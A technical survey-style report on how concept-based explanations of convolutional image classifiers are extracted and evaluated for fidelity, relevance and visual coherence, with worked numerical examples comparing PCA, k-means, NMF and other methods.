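# Evaluating Concept-Based Explanations of Convolutional Image Classifiers: Fidelity, Relevance and Coherence

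## What a concept-based explanation is and what can be asked of it

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output in terms of visual patterns that recur across many images, such as a floppy ear or striped fur. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that looks for ways for people to check why a trained model produces its outputs. The classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks, a long-established type of network for images. Researchers often test them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

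Suppose such a network receives a photograph of a husky standing in snow and gives the class "Siberian husky" a raw score of 6.4, the highest of any class. An explanation of that score could look like the table below. The numbers are invented, but the layout roughly follows *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020).

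| Concept | Prototypes shown to the user | Score in this photograph | Weight for "husky" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ear | Five training images, ears highlighted | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Grey and white fur | Five training images, flanks highlighted | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Snow | Five training images, ground highlighted | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to 6.0, so 0.4 of the raw score remains unexplained. The table also attributes part of the score to the snow, which a user would want to know before trying the classifier on a husky at the beach. But the table could be wrong, and checking it requires knowing where its numbers come from.

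### The parts of a convolutional classifier

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At every position, each filter computes a number that is high if the local patch matches the filter's pattern. The numbers from one filter form a channel, and the stacked channels form the feature map, a grid of height h and width w with a vector of c channel values at each position. In ResNet34, a common network, the last feature map has 512 channels on a grid of 7 by 7 positions (for the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels), so each vector describes one broad region of the photograph. Early layers respond mainly to edges and textures and later ones to larger things such as parts of objects, which is why Zhang and colleagues take their concepts from the last feature map.

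Most of these networks also apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each channel value is then zero or positive, so a pattern is either absent or present to some degree. Several extraction methods rely on the values never being negative.

Global average pooling then replaces each channel with its average over the grid, which leaves c numbers for the whole image. A final linear layer multiplies each number by a weight for the class, adds up the products and adds a constant to give the logit, the raw score of 6.4 in the example. The network computes one logit per class, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that averaging and weighting can be done in either order, so scoring each grid position separately and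 then averaging the scores gives the same logit, up to the constant.

To explain a network in terms of concepts, researchers cut it in two at some layer, the extraction layer. The part before the cut is the feature extractor, which turns an image into a feature map. The part after it is the classifier head, which turns the feature map into logits. A concept vector is a direction in the space of channel values at the cut. The methods differ in how they find such directions, but in the simplest case they rewrite the vector at every grid position as a sum of a few concept vectors, in varying amounts, plus a remainder:

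V = SP + U

Here V is the feature map with one row per grid position, P holds the concept vectors, S holds the amount of each concept at each position, and U is whatever the concepts fail to capture. If the cut is at the last feature map, only pooling and the linear layer come after it. With w for the weights of the class and b for its constant, Zhang and colleagues obtain

logit = avg(S)·Pw + avg(U)·w + b

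The first term corresponds to the husky table. The averages of S are the scores in the photograph, Pw gives the weights, and the products are the contributions. The second term is the missing 0.4, if b is zero. Dropping the second term leaves the surrogate, a simplified calculation that predicts from the concepts alone. We can compare its output with the network's.

This cut is convenient because Pw is the same for every image. If the cut comes earlier, the head is no longer linear, and a concept's weight becomes an average of slopes that may differ between images.

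### Heat maps, concepts and prototypes

The older way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, which colours the pixels of one image by their influence on the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give two reasons for seeking an alternative. First, a heat map covers only one image, so if the ears are highlighted more strongly in one cat photograph than in another, the user still cannot tell how much ears matter for cats in general. Second, the user cannot choose which patterns the map highlights.

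A heat map also doesn't show what the model detected in the regions it marks, hence the usual slogan that heat maps show where the model looks and concepts show what it sees. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ResNet50 that classified the "Man on the Moon" photograph as a shovel. A heat map marks the regions that drove this mistake, but a viewer who sees an astronaut there still can't tell why the photograph was classified as a shovel. The concepts that Fel and colleagues extracted were more informative. One was dirt, which is common in ImageNet's shovel pictures, and the other was ski pants, which people tend to wear when they shovel snow.

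The slogan is slightly overstated. The network contains a direction in channel space, but no name for it. Fel and colleagues chose the name "ski pants" after looking at the image crops that score highest on the direction, and another viewer might have chosen "padded fabric". Concepts also don't fully replace heat maps, since most methods still draw one map per concept to show where it appears in the image.

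In this report, a prototype is a training image, or a region of one, that the method shows to the user as typical of a concept. People name the concept by looking at its prototypes. Other papers use the word differently. Boubekki and Clemmensen use it for a vector that represents a concept, which is close to what others call a concept vector. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, use it for the six main features they extract per class. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, define a concept as a group of similar prototypes. Evaluation should distinguish prototypes from concept vectors, because a good vector can be illustrated with badly chosen images, and a person who sees only the images cannot tell.

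### Where the concepts come from

The approach began with concepts that people specify in advance. Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in 2018. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things (30 from a search engine were enough in some of their experiments) and a set of random pictures, and records the network's activations for both sets at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

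The next step is to nudge a zebra photograph's values a little way along that vector and see whether the zebra logit goes up. Formally this is a directional derivative, the slope of the logit h in the direction v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the layer's values on image x. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. Since any set of pictures yields some vector, even a random set, Kim and colleagues repeat the training many times (typically 500) with fresh random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

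TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, gave this as the reason to discover concepts automatically. Their method, ACE, groups similar image segments without any labels. For the class "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, above the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst could have confirmed the importance of jerseys quickly with TCAV, but only after suspecting it. The drawback of automatic discovery is that nobody has specified what a discovered concept should represent, whereas a concept chosen by an analyst, such as "striped", at least has a set of striped pictures to compare against.

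Labelled concepts are still useful for testing a specific suspicion. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a later relative of TCAV, examines a photograph of an ox that a network classified as a dalmatian, and attributes more than half of the dalmatian logit to the concept "spotted".

All the methods described so far are post hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to a trained network. The alternative is to build a network that computes its answer from concepts. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) do this in *FaCT*, with layers chosen so that each logit is exactly the sum of its concept contributions. In one of their examples, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". In a post-hoc explanation, the concepts are not part of the network's calculation, so researchers have to estimate their importance afterwards.

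Building the explanation into a network can lower its accuracy. When Boubekki and Clemmensen trained ProtoPNet, an early network of this kind, on a set of bird photographs, it classified 66.4% of the test images correctly, against 79.1% for an ordinary network. *FaCT* stays competitive on ImageNet, so the loss is not inevitable. A harder problem is that the built-in explanation applies only to the new network, not to one already in use. Anyone who has to explain an existing classifier therefore needs to use post-hoc concepts and test them.

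### Three questions

The explanation of the husky photograph can be tested for three properties. It has fidelity if the contributions add up to something close to the network's logit, on this photograph and on others. It has relevance, which many papers call importance, if ears, fur and snow influence the logit by about the amounts given in the table. It has visual coherence if the regions labeled "pointed ear" all show pointed ears.

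An explanation that does well on one of these questions may do badly on the others. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of extracting concepts and found that the one with the best fidelity produced the concepts that people had the most trouble recognising. Fel and colleagues warn of the opposite case, in which a concept makes sense to a person but the network does not use it.

Relevance has more than one meaning. Kim and colleagues measure it as a slope, which is how the network's output would change with a little more of the concept. Ghorbani and colleagues define importance as necessity, meaning that the network needs the concept to get the class right. If a network can recognise a husky by its fur alone, ears may have a steep slope without being necessary. Relevance can also refer to a class or to a single image. Li and colleagues complain that earlier methods gave "steering wheel"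 the same importance in every car picture, including those with no steering wheel in view. The husky table lists a weight for the class and a contribution for the photograph.

### One word, several measures

"Coherence" causes the most trouble, because three groups of authors have given it three unrelated meanings.

Ghorbani and colleagues say that examples of a concept should look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts. Li and colleagues cite that work but define coherence differently. They compare the network's internal representation of an image segment with its representation of the whole image the segment came from, and call the importance scores coherent if the concepts that best express the whole image also have the highest scores. A concept that mixed ears with paws could do well on this measure if both were typical of the dog.

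The third meaning comes from signal processing. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats the network's and the surrogate's predictions as two series and computes their spectral coherence, a measure of linear association. It then averages this value with fidelity to produce a "Faith score". The paper describes a coherent explainer as one whose prototypes are consistent with the distinguished regions of the image, but the formula uses neither prototypes nor image regions, so a high score is no evidence that the concepts make visual sense.

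From here on, "visual coherence" means the first of these and "spectral coherence" means the third, and "coherence" does not appear alone. "Consistency" would be ambiguous too, because Akpudo and colleagues use it for the spectral measure and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use it for the visual property.

"Faithfulness" and "fidelity" have overlapping meanings and are used less consistently. Zhang and colleagues use fidelity for agreement between the surrogate's predictions and the network's. Li and colleagues call importance scores faithful if they correlate with the drop in output when the concepts are removed, which makes faithfulness a test of relevance. *FACE* (2025) defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the model's decision-making and measures it by tracking accuracy as concepts are deleted and reinserted. In *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a method for auditing concept explanations,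 faithfulness is a correlation coefficient reported separately for each concept.

Such choices can change the result of an evaluation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat fidelity as a synonym of faithfulness and prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the prediction holds when only the named features remain, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether it fails when they are removed. Suppose a network can recognise a husky from its ears alone or from its fur alone. An explanation that names only the ears then passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is one requirement that leaves several choices open, and that anyone who picks a measure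 has to justify it by its intended use. They studied explanations in terms of input features, not concepts, but the husky example applies to both.

Fidelity should also not be treated as the whole of faithfulness. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines classifiers that convert an existing network's features into concept scores and predict from those scores. Its experiments, some of which replace learned concepts with random projections, show that high accuracy on the final task does not establish that the scores measure the concepts they are labelled with. Agreement between a surrogate and a network is similarly limited as evidence, because the surrogate's concept contributions can add up to the right output even when the individual contributions are wrong. Below, "fidelity" therefore means only the match between the surrogate's outputs and the network's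 on the same images, and "faithfulness" means the wider property of reflecting what the network computes.

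## How methods extract concepts and choose prototypes

Automatic extraction usually starts from a set of images of one class and ends with a short list of concept vectors, each illustrated by a few pictures. The methods differ in how they divide the images, find the vectors and choose the pictures. These choices limit what anyone can test later. For example, if a method discards most of the activations, nobody can rebuild the network's output from what is left.

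### Clustering image segments

In ACE, the earliest of these methods, Ghorbani and colleagues take 50 images of a class and cut each one into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. They do this three times per image, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pool contains whole objects as well as parts and textures. They then resize every segment to the network's input size, fill the area around it with grey, and record the network's activations at a late layer.

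K-means clustering then divides the activation vectors into k groups so that each vector lies close to the centre of its group. Ghorbani and colleagues use 25 groups. They rely on an earlier finding that the closer two patches' activations are in late layers, the more similar the patches tend to look to people.

ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre. It keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images. ACE presumably counts the segments before trimming each cluster, since 40 segments cannot outnumber 50 images. Asphalt passes this filter because it appears in most pictures of police vans, but a patch of grass from a single photograph does not. ACE then ranks the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores.

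Fifty images yield about 7,250 segments, of which ACE keeps at most 1,000. Zhang and colleagues object that the information lost cannot be measured, because the clusters cannot be mapped back to the network's prediction. Fel and colleagues, in the CRAFT paper, add that the grey filling may influence the activations. Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE can return near-duplicate concepts. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as separate concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them.

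### Factorising the feature map

Zhang and colleagues avoid segments altogether. Their method, ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations), runs whole images through the network and treats the vector at every grid position as one example. The feature maps of n images form a block of n × h × w × c numbers, which ICE flattens into a matrix V with n·h·w rows and c columns. A thousand images on a 7 by 7 grid give 49,000 rows. ICE then looks for the c' concept vectors in P and the scores in S that come as close to V as possible:

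minimise ‖V − SP‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The method has "invertible" in its name because multiplying the scores by P gives an approximate feature map, which the rest of the network can process like any other.

Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of solving the problem: k-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative entries in S or P. They recommend NMF, although some later papers list ICE as the PCA method. NMF finds S and P together during training. P then stays fixed, and a new image needs only new scores.

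To illustrate this second stage, suppose a layer has three channels and training has produced two concept vectors, P1 = (2, 1, 0) and P2 = (0, 1, 3). A new image gives a grid with four positions.

| Position | Channel values (V) | Scores (S) | Rebuilt values (SP) | Residual (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
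| 3 | (2, 2, 3) | (1, 1) | (2, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (5.5, 1, 7) | (2, 2) | (4, 4, 6) | (1.5, −3, 1) |

The first three rows are easy to check by eye. For position 4 we need the scores s1 and s2 that minimise

(5.5 − 2s1)² + (1 − s1 − s2)² + (7 − 3s2)²

Setting both slopes to zero gives 5s1 + s2 = 12 and s1 + 10s2 = 22, so both scores are 2. The rebuilt vector has far too much of channel 2, but the residual is at right angles to both P1 and P2, so no other mixture of them comes closer to the original. The residual's squared length is 12.25, compared with 112.25 for the whole feature map, so the concepts fail to capture about 11% of the total. Each concept's average score over the four positions is 1.

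### What each constraint buys

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that k-means, PCA and NMF all minimise ‖V − SP‖² and differ only in their constraints on S and P. This is known as dictionary learning, where P is the dictionary and S gives the amount of each dictionary entry in each vector of V.

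With k-means, each row of S has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each position belongs to only one concept. If P1 and P2 were cluster centres, position 3 would go to P2, the nearer centre, and everything it shares with P1 would end up in the residual. At position 4, the squared error would rise from 12.25 to 46.25. But every rebuilt vector is the centre of a cluster of real activations, so the rest of the network only receives vectors similar to ones it has already processed.

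PCA requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to each other but lets the scores be negative. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem guarantees that no other set of c' directions rebuilds the data more accurately. For the four positions above, the best two directions would leave a squared error of only about 3, even without PCA's usual step of subtracting the mean. But one of those directions would have both positive and negative entries, and a negative amount of a visual pattern is hard to picture. Fel and colleagues mention two further drawbacks. PCA captures variation, so it may miss a dog's head if every picture of the class contains one. Its reconstructions can also contain negative channel values, which a layer that ends in ReLU never produces.

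NMF can only add patterns together, which encourages it to find parts. Its ban on negative entries also narrows the choice of concept vectors. In the example, the pair (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3) would rebuild all four positions exactly as well as P1 and P2 do, but the ban excludes it, along with every other pair except rescaled versions of P1 and P2. Real feature maps rarely narrow the choice this far. Akpudo and colleagues criticize NMF for starting from random values and returning different factors on every run. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, make the general point that many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, so reconstruction error alone cannot show which of them is meaningful.

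Fel and colleagues also measured these trade-offs. The figures below are for the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, matched the concepts across subsets and compared their vectors.

| Method | Constraint | Relative reconstruction error | Share of scores that are zero | Instability |
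|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Concept vectors at right angles | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| k-means | One concept per example | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | No negative entries | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

NMF comes second in every column, and much of its appeal is that it doesn't do badly on any measure. The errors are large in all three rows, though. A relative error of 0.54 means that the residual is more than half as long as the activation vector. How much this error matters depends on whether the classifier head uses the information that the concepts don't capture.

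### Crops and earlier layers

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) combines ACE's use of image regions with ICE's factorisation. Fel and colleagues start from the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their labels, because they want to explain the network, including its mistakes. They take random rectangular crops and enlarge them to the input size. These crops need no grey filling, and the training of many modern networks already includes crops. Average pooling turns each crop into one vector, so V has a row per crop instead of a row per grid position. NMF then finds the concepts, and the scores for a new image come from the same calculation as for position 4 above.

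They say they departed from ICE partly because it finds localised concepts, treating grass at the bottom of a picture as a different concept from grass at the top. This is hard to reconcile with ICE's procedure, which flattens the feature map and so discards the position of each vector. Two patches of grass get different scores only if the network gives them different channel values.

CRAFT's recursive step breaks down concepts that users cannot interpret. A network's later layers tend to merge the patterns within a class, which helps separate the classes, so a concept taken from the last layer may combine several patterns. CRAFT selects the 10% of crops that score highest on such a concept, records their activations at an earlier layer and factorises again. This produces sub-concepts, which the user can split further. ACE and ICE require the user to choose one extraction layer in advance,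 whereas CRAFT lets the depth vary from concept to concept. However, the user decides which concepts to split, so two people could produce different hierarchies for the same network.

### Subspaces in place of single vectors

The methods described so far represent each concept as a single direction, which can vary only in strength, but a concept such as fur also varies in length and colour. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) therefore let a concept be a subspace spanned by two or more directions, such as a plane. They argue that this covers the network's reasoning with fewer concepts, because one subspace can replace several directions that each capture only part of a concept.

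MCD first groups activation vectors with sparse subspace clustering, which expresses each vector as a combination of as few others as possible. Vectors from the same subspace tend to appear in each other's combinations, so a second clustering step uses these links to recover the groups. PCA then finds a basis for each group, and a rule of thumb sets the number of dimensions. The method takes a lot of computation because it relates vectors to one another. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), which compares MCD with other methods, uses a random sample of 10,000 vectors for any class that has more.

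MCD also gives the leftovers a place of their own. Vielhaben and colleagues add one more subspace, the orthogonal complement, which contains every direction at right angles to all the concepts. Each activation vector φ then splits into one piece per concept and a piece for the complement, with nothing missing:

φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φ^⊥

If only pooling and a linear layer follow, multiplying each piece by the class weights gives contributions that add up exactly to the logit, apart from the constant b. In the worked example, the complement of P1 and P2 is the line through (3, −6, 2), and the residual at position 4 lies on it. In the husky table, the missing 0.4 would get its own row. This row makes the sum exact but doesn't show the user what the network detected, so an exact sum is informative only if the value in that row is small.

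MCD locates concepts on the coarse grid of the feature map, so its regions are blocky and may not follow the outline of any object. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues therefore return to segments in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Their version, HU-MCD, divides each image with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and keeps the finest division in which every region covers at least 1% of the image.

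Like ACE, HU-MCD has to deal with the area around each segment. Instead of filling it with a colour, HU-MCD passes a mask through the network along with the image, so that each layer can drop values that depend only on the hidden area. Grobrügge and colleagues apply the mask after the first convolution, which lets a narrow band of the surroundings through. Otherwise, the padding at the edges could wipe out the shape of a small object such as a tyre. They shrink the mask for regions larger than a quarter of the image, because if a dog were cut out of the background, the outline of the hole would reveal it. They describe this approach as pragmatic but not flawless.

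HU-MCD also chooses the number of concepts, which most methods leave to the user. ACE uses 25, TraNCE uses 32, and Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50 in steps of five. For HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues set the number to the average number of segments per image. This adapts to the class, but it depends on how a segmentation model divides the images and not on anything in the classifier.

The same reliance on segments may limit what the method can find, because a texture or a colour often has no outline for a segmentation model to follow. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses a rival technique, describes HU-MCD's concepts as coarse, giving "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" as examples. Its own method separates commercial airplanes from military aircraft, and landing airplanes from flying ones.

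### Tying concepts to predictions

All of these methods find concepts that describe the activations, without using the network's output. NMF will assign a concept vector to a common pattern even if that pattern doesn't affect the classifier's output, and may miss a rare pattern on which the output depends.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, were early to put predictions into the objective. Their method often goes by the name ConceptSHAP, which is strictly the name of the importance score they calculate afterwards. To extract concepts, they compare every patch of an image with each concept vector and set low similarities to zero. A small neural network g then tries to turn these concept scores back into activations, which the original classifier head processes as usual. Training adjusts g and the concept vectors together,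 but leaves the classifier alone, to maximise

log (probability of the correct label) + R

The term R is meant to keep the concepts readable. It rises when a concept is close to its nearest image patches and falls when two concepts resemble each other.

This method has two weaknesses. The first part of the objective rewards the correct label, which is not always the label the network chose, so the concepts may come to explain the task rather than the network. Also, g has a hidden layer of 500 units, so it can compute information that the concepts do not show in a human-readable form.

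*FACE* (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction) stays closer to the network. It keeps NMF and adds a penalty:

minimise ½‖V − SP‖² + λ · KL(h(V) ‖ h(SP)), with no negative entries in S or P

Here h is the classifier head followed by softmax, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities from the rebuilt activations match the original ones and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets the weight of the KL term. The usual fast methods for NMF don't work with this extra term, so the procedure updates S and P in turn by gradient descent and sets any negative entries to zero.

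The worked example shows why the penalty might help. The rebuilt vector at position 4 overstates channel 2 by 3. This error matters much more for a class that puts heavy weight on channel 2 than for one that gives it no weight, but ‖V − SP‖ is the same for both.

A small reconstruction error gives some control over the predictions, although *FACE* states that it gives none. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that the output error is at most the reconstruction error multiplied by a constant. For a single logit from a linear layer, the constant is the length of the weight vector. If the weights are large, this limit may be too loose to rule out a different prediction. The KL penalty acts on the predictions directly, but like any measure of fidelity, it checks only the combined effect of the concepts.

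### Neural networks as extractors

NMF works with the whole matrix V at once, which is difficult with many millions of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder solves a similar problem with a small neural network that learns from one batch at a time. Its encoder, typically a single layer, turns an activation vector into concept scores, and its decoder multiplies the scores by P as before. The autoencoder adds a limit on how many concepts can be active at once. The TopK variant keeps only the K highest scores, and other variants set low scores to zero or penalise their sum. Because only a few concepts are active for each vector, the dictionary can hold many concepts, often more than the layer has channels.

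In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and on three other large vision models. For a given number of active concepts, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately than variants of NMF did, but their dictionaries were unstable. When the researchers changed only the random seed, the matched concept vectors from two runs on the vision model DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. They interpreted this to mean that roughly half of the concepts would survive a second run. A user who sees the explanation from only one run cannot tell which concepts would reappear in another.

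The proposed remedy requires every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. P1 and P2 in the example would qualify, since they equal the activation vectors at positions 1 and 2. This restriction raised stability to about the level of the older methods, and a version that permits small departures from it also matched ordinary sparse autoencoders in reconstruction.

Akpudo and colleagues drop the linear decoder, arguing that SP is too simple for classes that differ only in fine details, such as similar breeds of dog. Their method, TraNCE, uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder returns a mean and a variance for every score instead of a single number, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from values drawn from the distribution these define. The encoder reduces a layer's c channels to c/2, then c/4 and finally c' concepts, and the decoder mirrors these steps.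 For a ResNet50, 2,048 channels become 32 concepts. They train a new autoencoder for every class and network they explain.

A non-linear decoder can follow curved patterns in the data, but it makes the explanation harder to read. With a linear decoder and a linear head, each concept adds its contribution regardless of the others. Kůr and colleagues show that when either is non-linear, the same concept can have three different contributions, depending on whether it is added to an empty representation, removed from the full one or measured by its slope. TraNCE still reports one weight per concept, which Akpudo and colleagues obtain by treating the trained autoencoder as approximately a product of scores and a fixed matrix of concept vectors. These weights describe the autoencoder's own calculation only to the extent that its decomposition is in fact linear.

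### Choosing the pictures

Most methods illustrate a concept with the images that score highest on it. ICE averages each concept's scores over the grid and picks the images with the highest averages. To mark the relevant region, it rescales each image's score map to run from 0 to 1 and highlights only the areas above 0.5.

This can mislead, as the worked example shows. Concept 1 scores 1, 0, 1 and 2 at the four positions, which rescale to 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so only position 4 is above the threshold. Concept 2 scores 0, 1, 1 and 2, and again only position 4 remains. A user would see the same patch as the illustration of both concepts, even though it is the only patch that the concepts describe badly. Position 1, which matches P1 perfectly, is left out because its values are smaller.

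MCD ranks images by their strongest single position instead of the average, which favours images where the concept is strong in one small area over images where it is moderate throughout. CRAFT shows the highest-scoring crops, and HU-MCD the highest-scoring segments, so neither needs a threshold to mark the region. However, all these methods show extreme examples of a concept, which may look more alike than the hundreds of images where it is weaker.

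TraNCE chooses its prototypes with MMD-critic, an existing algorithm that looks for typical examples. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far a small set of images is from representing the whole collection. Given a function k that measures the similarity of two images, minimising it amounts to maximising

2 × (average k between prototypes and all images) − (average k among the prototypes)

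The first term favours pictures that resemble many others, and the second discourages the algorithm from picking the same kind of picture five times. This seems to show a concept's range better than taking the top five. But the objective Akpudo and colleagues print contains no concept scores, so the algorithm will return typical pictures of the class unless the pool of images has already been narrowed to one concept or k compares images by that concept.

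Akpudo and colleagues also replace ICE's threshold, which they regard as arbitrary, with a colour scale that runs from dark grey for weak activation through blue to red for strong. They multiply each score by a Bessel function of that score, choosing this family of wave-like curves for its smoothness. Because the curves fall as well as rise, a higher score can produce a lower value. With the simplest Bessel function, J0, the scores 1, 0, 1 and 2 become 0.77, 0, 0.77 and 0.45, so the strongest position looks weaker than two others. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 would preserve their order, but the published formula does not include this step. Akpudo and colleagues also say that the colours reveal what the network avoided, but a low score only means that the concept is weak at that position.

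Networks with built-in explanations can learn their prototypes during training. ProtoPNet classifies an image by how closely its parts resemble the learned prototypes, so nobody has to match example images to concepts after training. However, it needs a special architecture and has to be trained from scratch.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) credits EPIC, a more recent method, with bringing prototype explanations to trained networks without retraining them. EPIC still needs a collection of images to search for prototypes, and a hospital, for example, may be unable to share its images. *ProDG* therefore generates the prototypes instead.

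ProDG first rotates the space of channel values, so that each new channel responds, ideally, to one visual pattern. It applies the matching rotation to the final layer's weights, which leaves every logit unchanged. An image generator then produces pictures for each channel. Training alternates between improving the rotation and improving the generator's text inputs, and in both cases the aim is high purity, defined as

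purity = (highest value of the channel) / (length of the whole vector at that position)

A purity of 1 means that no other channel is active where the channel peaks. If we apply the same measure to the scores in the worked example, position 4, with scores of 2 and 2, has a purity of 0.71 for either concept, whereas position 1 has a purity of 1 for concept 1. A purity criterion would have flagged the ambiguous patch that ICE's threshold selects.

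A weakness of generated prototypes is that they show what an image generator can produce to activate a channel, which may not be what activated it in the training data. ProDG starts each channel's text input from a class name and penalises large departures from it, so the images may resemble typical examples of the class more than the evidence the network actually uses. When ACE identified jerseys as the main concept for "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues could check this by counting jerseys in the training photographs, but a user who has only generated images cannot do the same.

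## Reconstruction tests of fidelity

A reconstruction test checks whether the concepts keep the information that the network's output depends on. The tester runs an image through the feature extractor, computes the concept scores, and multiplies them by the concept vectors to get an approximate feature map, SP. The tester then runs the classifier head on both SP and the real feature map V and compares the outputs. If the outputs agree on many images, the residual U contains little that the head uses.

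We can try this on the four grid positions of the worked example. Suppose the head averages each channel over the grid, and class A has the weights (1, −1, 2) and no constant. The real channel averages are (2.375, 1.25, 3.25), so the true logit is 2.375 − 1.25 + 6.5 = 7.625. The rebuilt averages are (2, 2, 3), which give a logit of 2 − 2 + 6 = 6. The surrogate's logit is too low by 1.625, or 21.3% of the true logit.

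A quicker way to get the same 6 is to multiply P1 and P2 by the class weights, which gives 1 and 5. Both concepts have an average score of 1, so these are also their contributions, and they add up to 6.

The residual accounts for only about 11% of the feature map's squared length, yet the logit is off by 21%. These figures have no fixed relation because the logit error depends on the class, so how well the same two concepts reproduce a logit can vary widely between classes. For a class with the weights (2, 1, 0), the rebuilt logit would be exact, since the residual is at right angles to that vector. For a class with the weights (3, −6, 2), the true logit would be 6.125 and the rebuilt logit would be 0.

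### Labels and logits

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced this test along with ICE, measure agreement in two ways:

label fidelity = (images with the same label from network and surrogate) / (all images)

relative error = Σ|F(i) − F̂(i)| / Σ|F(i)|

Here F(i) is the network's logit for image i, F̂(i) is the surrogate's, and the sums run over the test images. The second formula divides one total by another, so images with large logits count for more. Later papers sometimes change this formula. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) restates it as the average of the relative errors for individual images. If two images have logits of 10 and 1 and the surrogate misses each by 1, the original formula gives 18% and the restated one gives 55%.

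To see what happens to labels, we add a second class, B, with weights (1, 1, 1). The table compares three ways of describing the same four positions with two concepts. The PCA row uses the two directions that best reconstruct these positions when the mean is not subtracted. The NMF row uses P1 and P2, and the k-means row treats P1 and P2 as cluster centres.

| Feature map | Logit for A | Relative error for A | Logit for B | Label |
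|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | – | 6.88 | A |
| Rebuilt, PCA | 8.23 | 8% | 6.58 | A |
| Rebuilt, NMF | 6.00 | 21% | 7.00 | B |
| Rebuilt, k-means | 4.00 | 48% | 3.75 | A |

K-means has by far the largest error but preserves the label, because it reduces both logits by nearly half without changing their order. NMF reproduces the logit for B almost exactly, but its moderate error on A is enough to change the label. Label fidelity can therefore miss large errors, and it is sensitive to small ones when two classes have similar logits.

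PCA does best on A's logit here, but it may not for every class, because the theorem that makes PCA the most accurate method applies to the feature map, not the output. For the class with weights (2, 1, 0), P1 and P2 reproduce the logit exactly, whereas the PCA directions miss it by about 6%.

### The first large experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on two ResNet50 networks, one trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other fine-tuned on 200 classes of birds. For every class they trained a separate extractor with each method, using 5 to 50 concepts. The evaluation took about 1,000 hours of computing. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, and clustering did worst. NMF came close to PCA, although the gap grew with the number of concepts.

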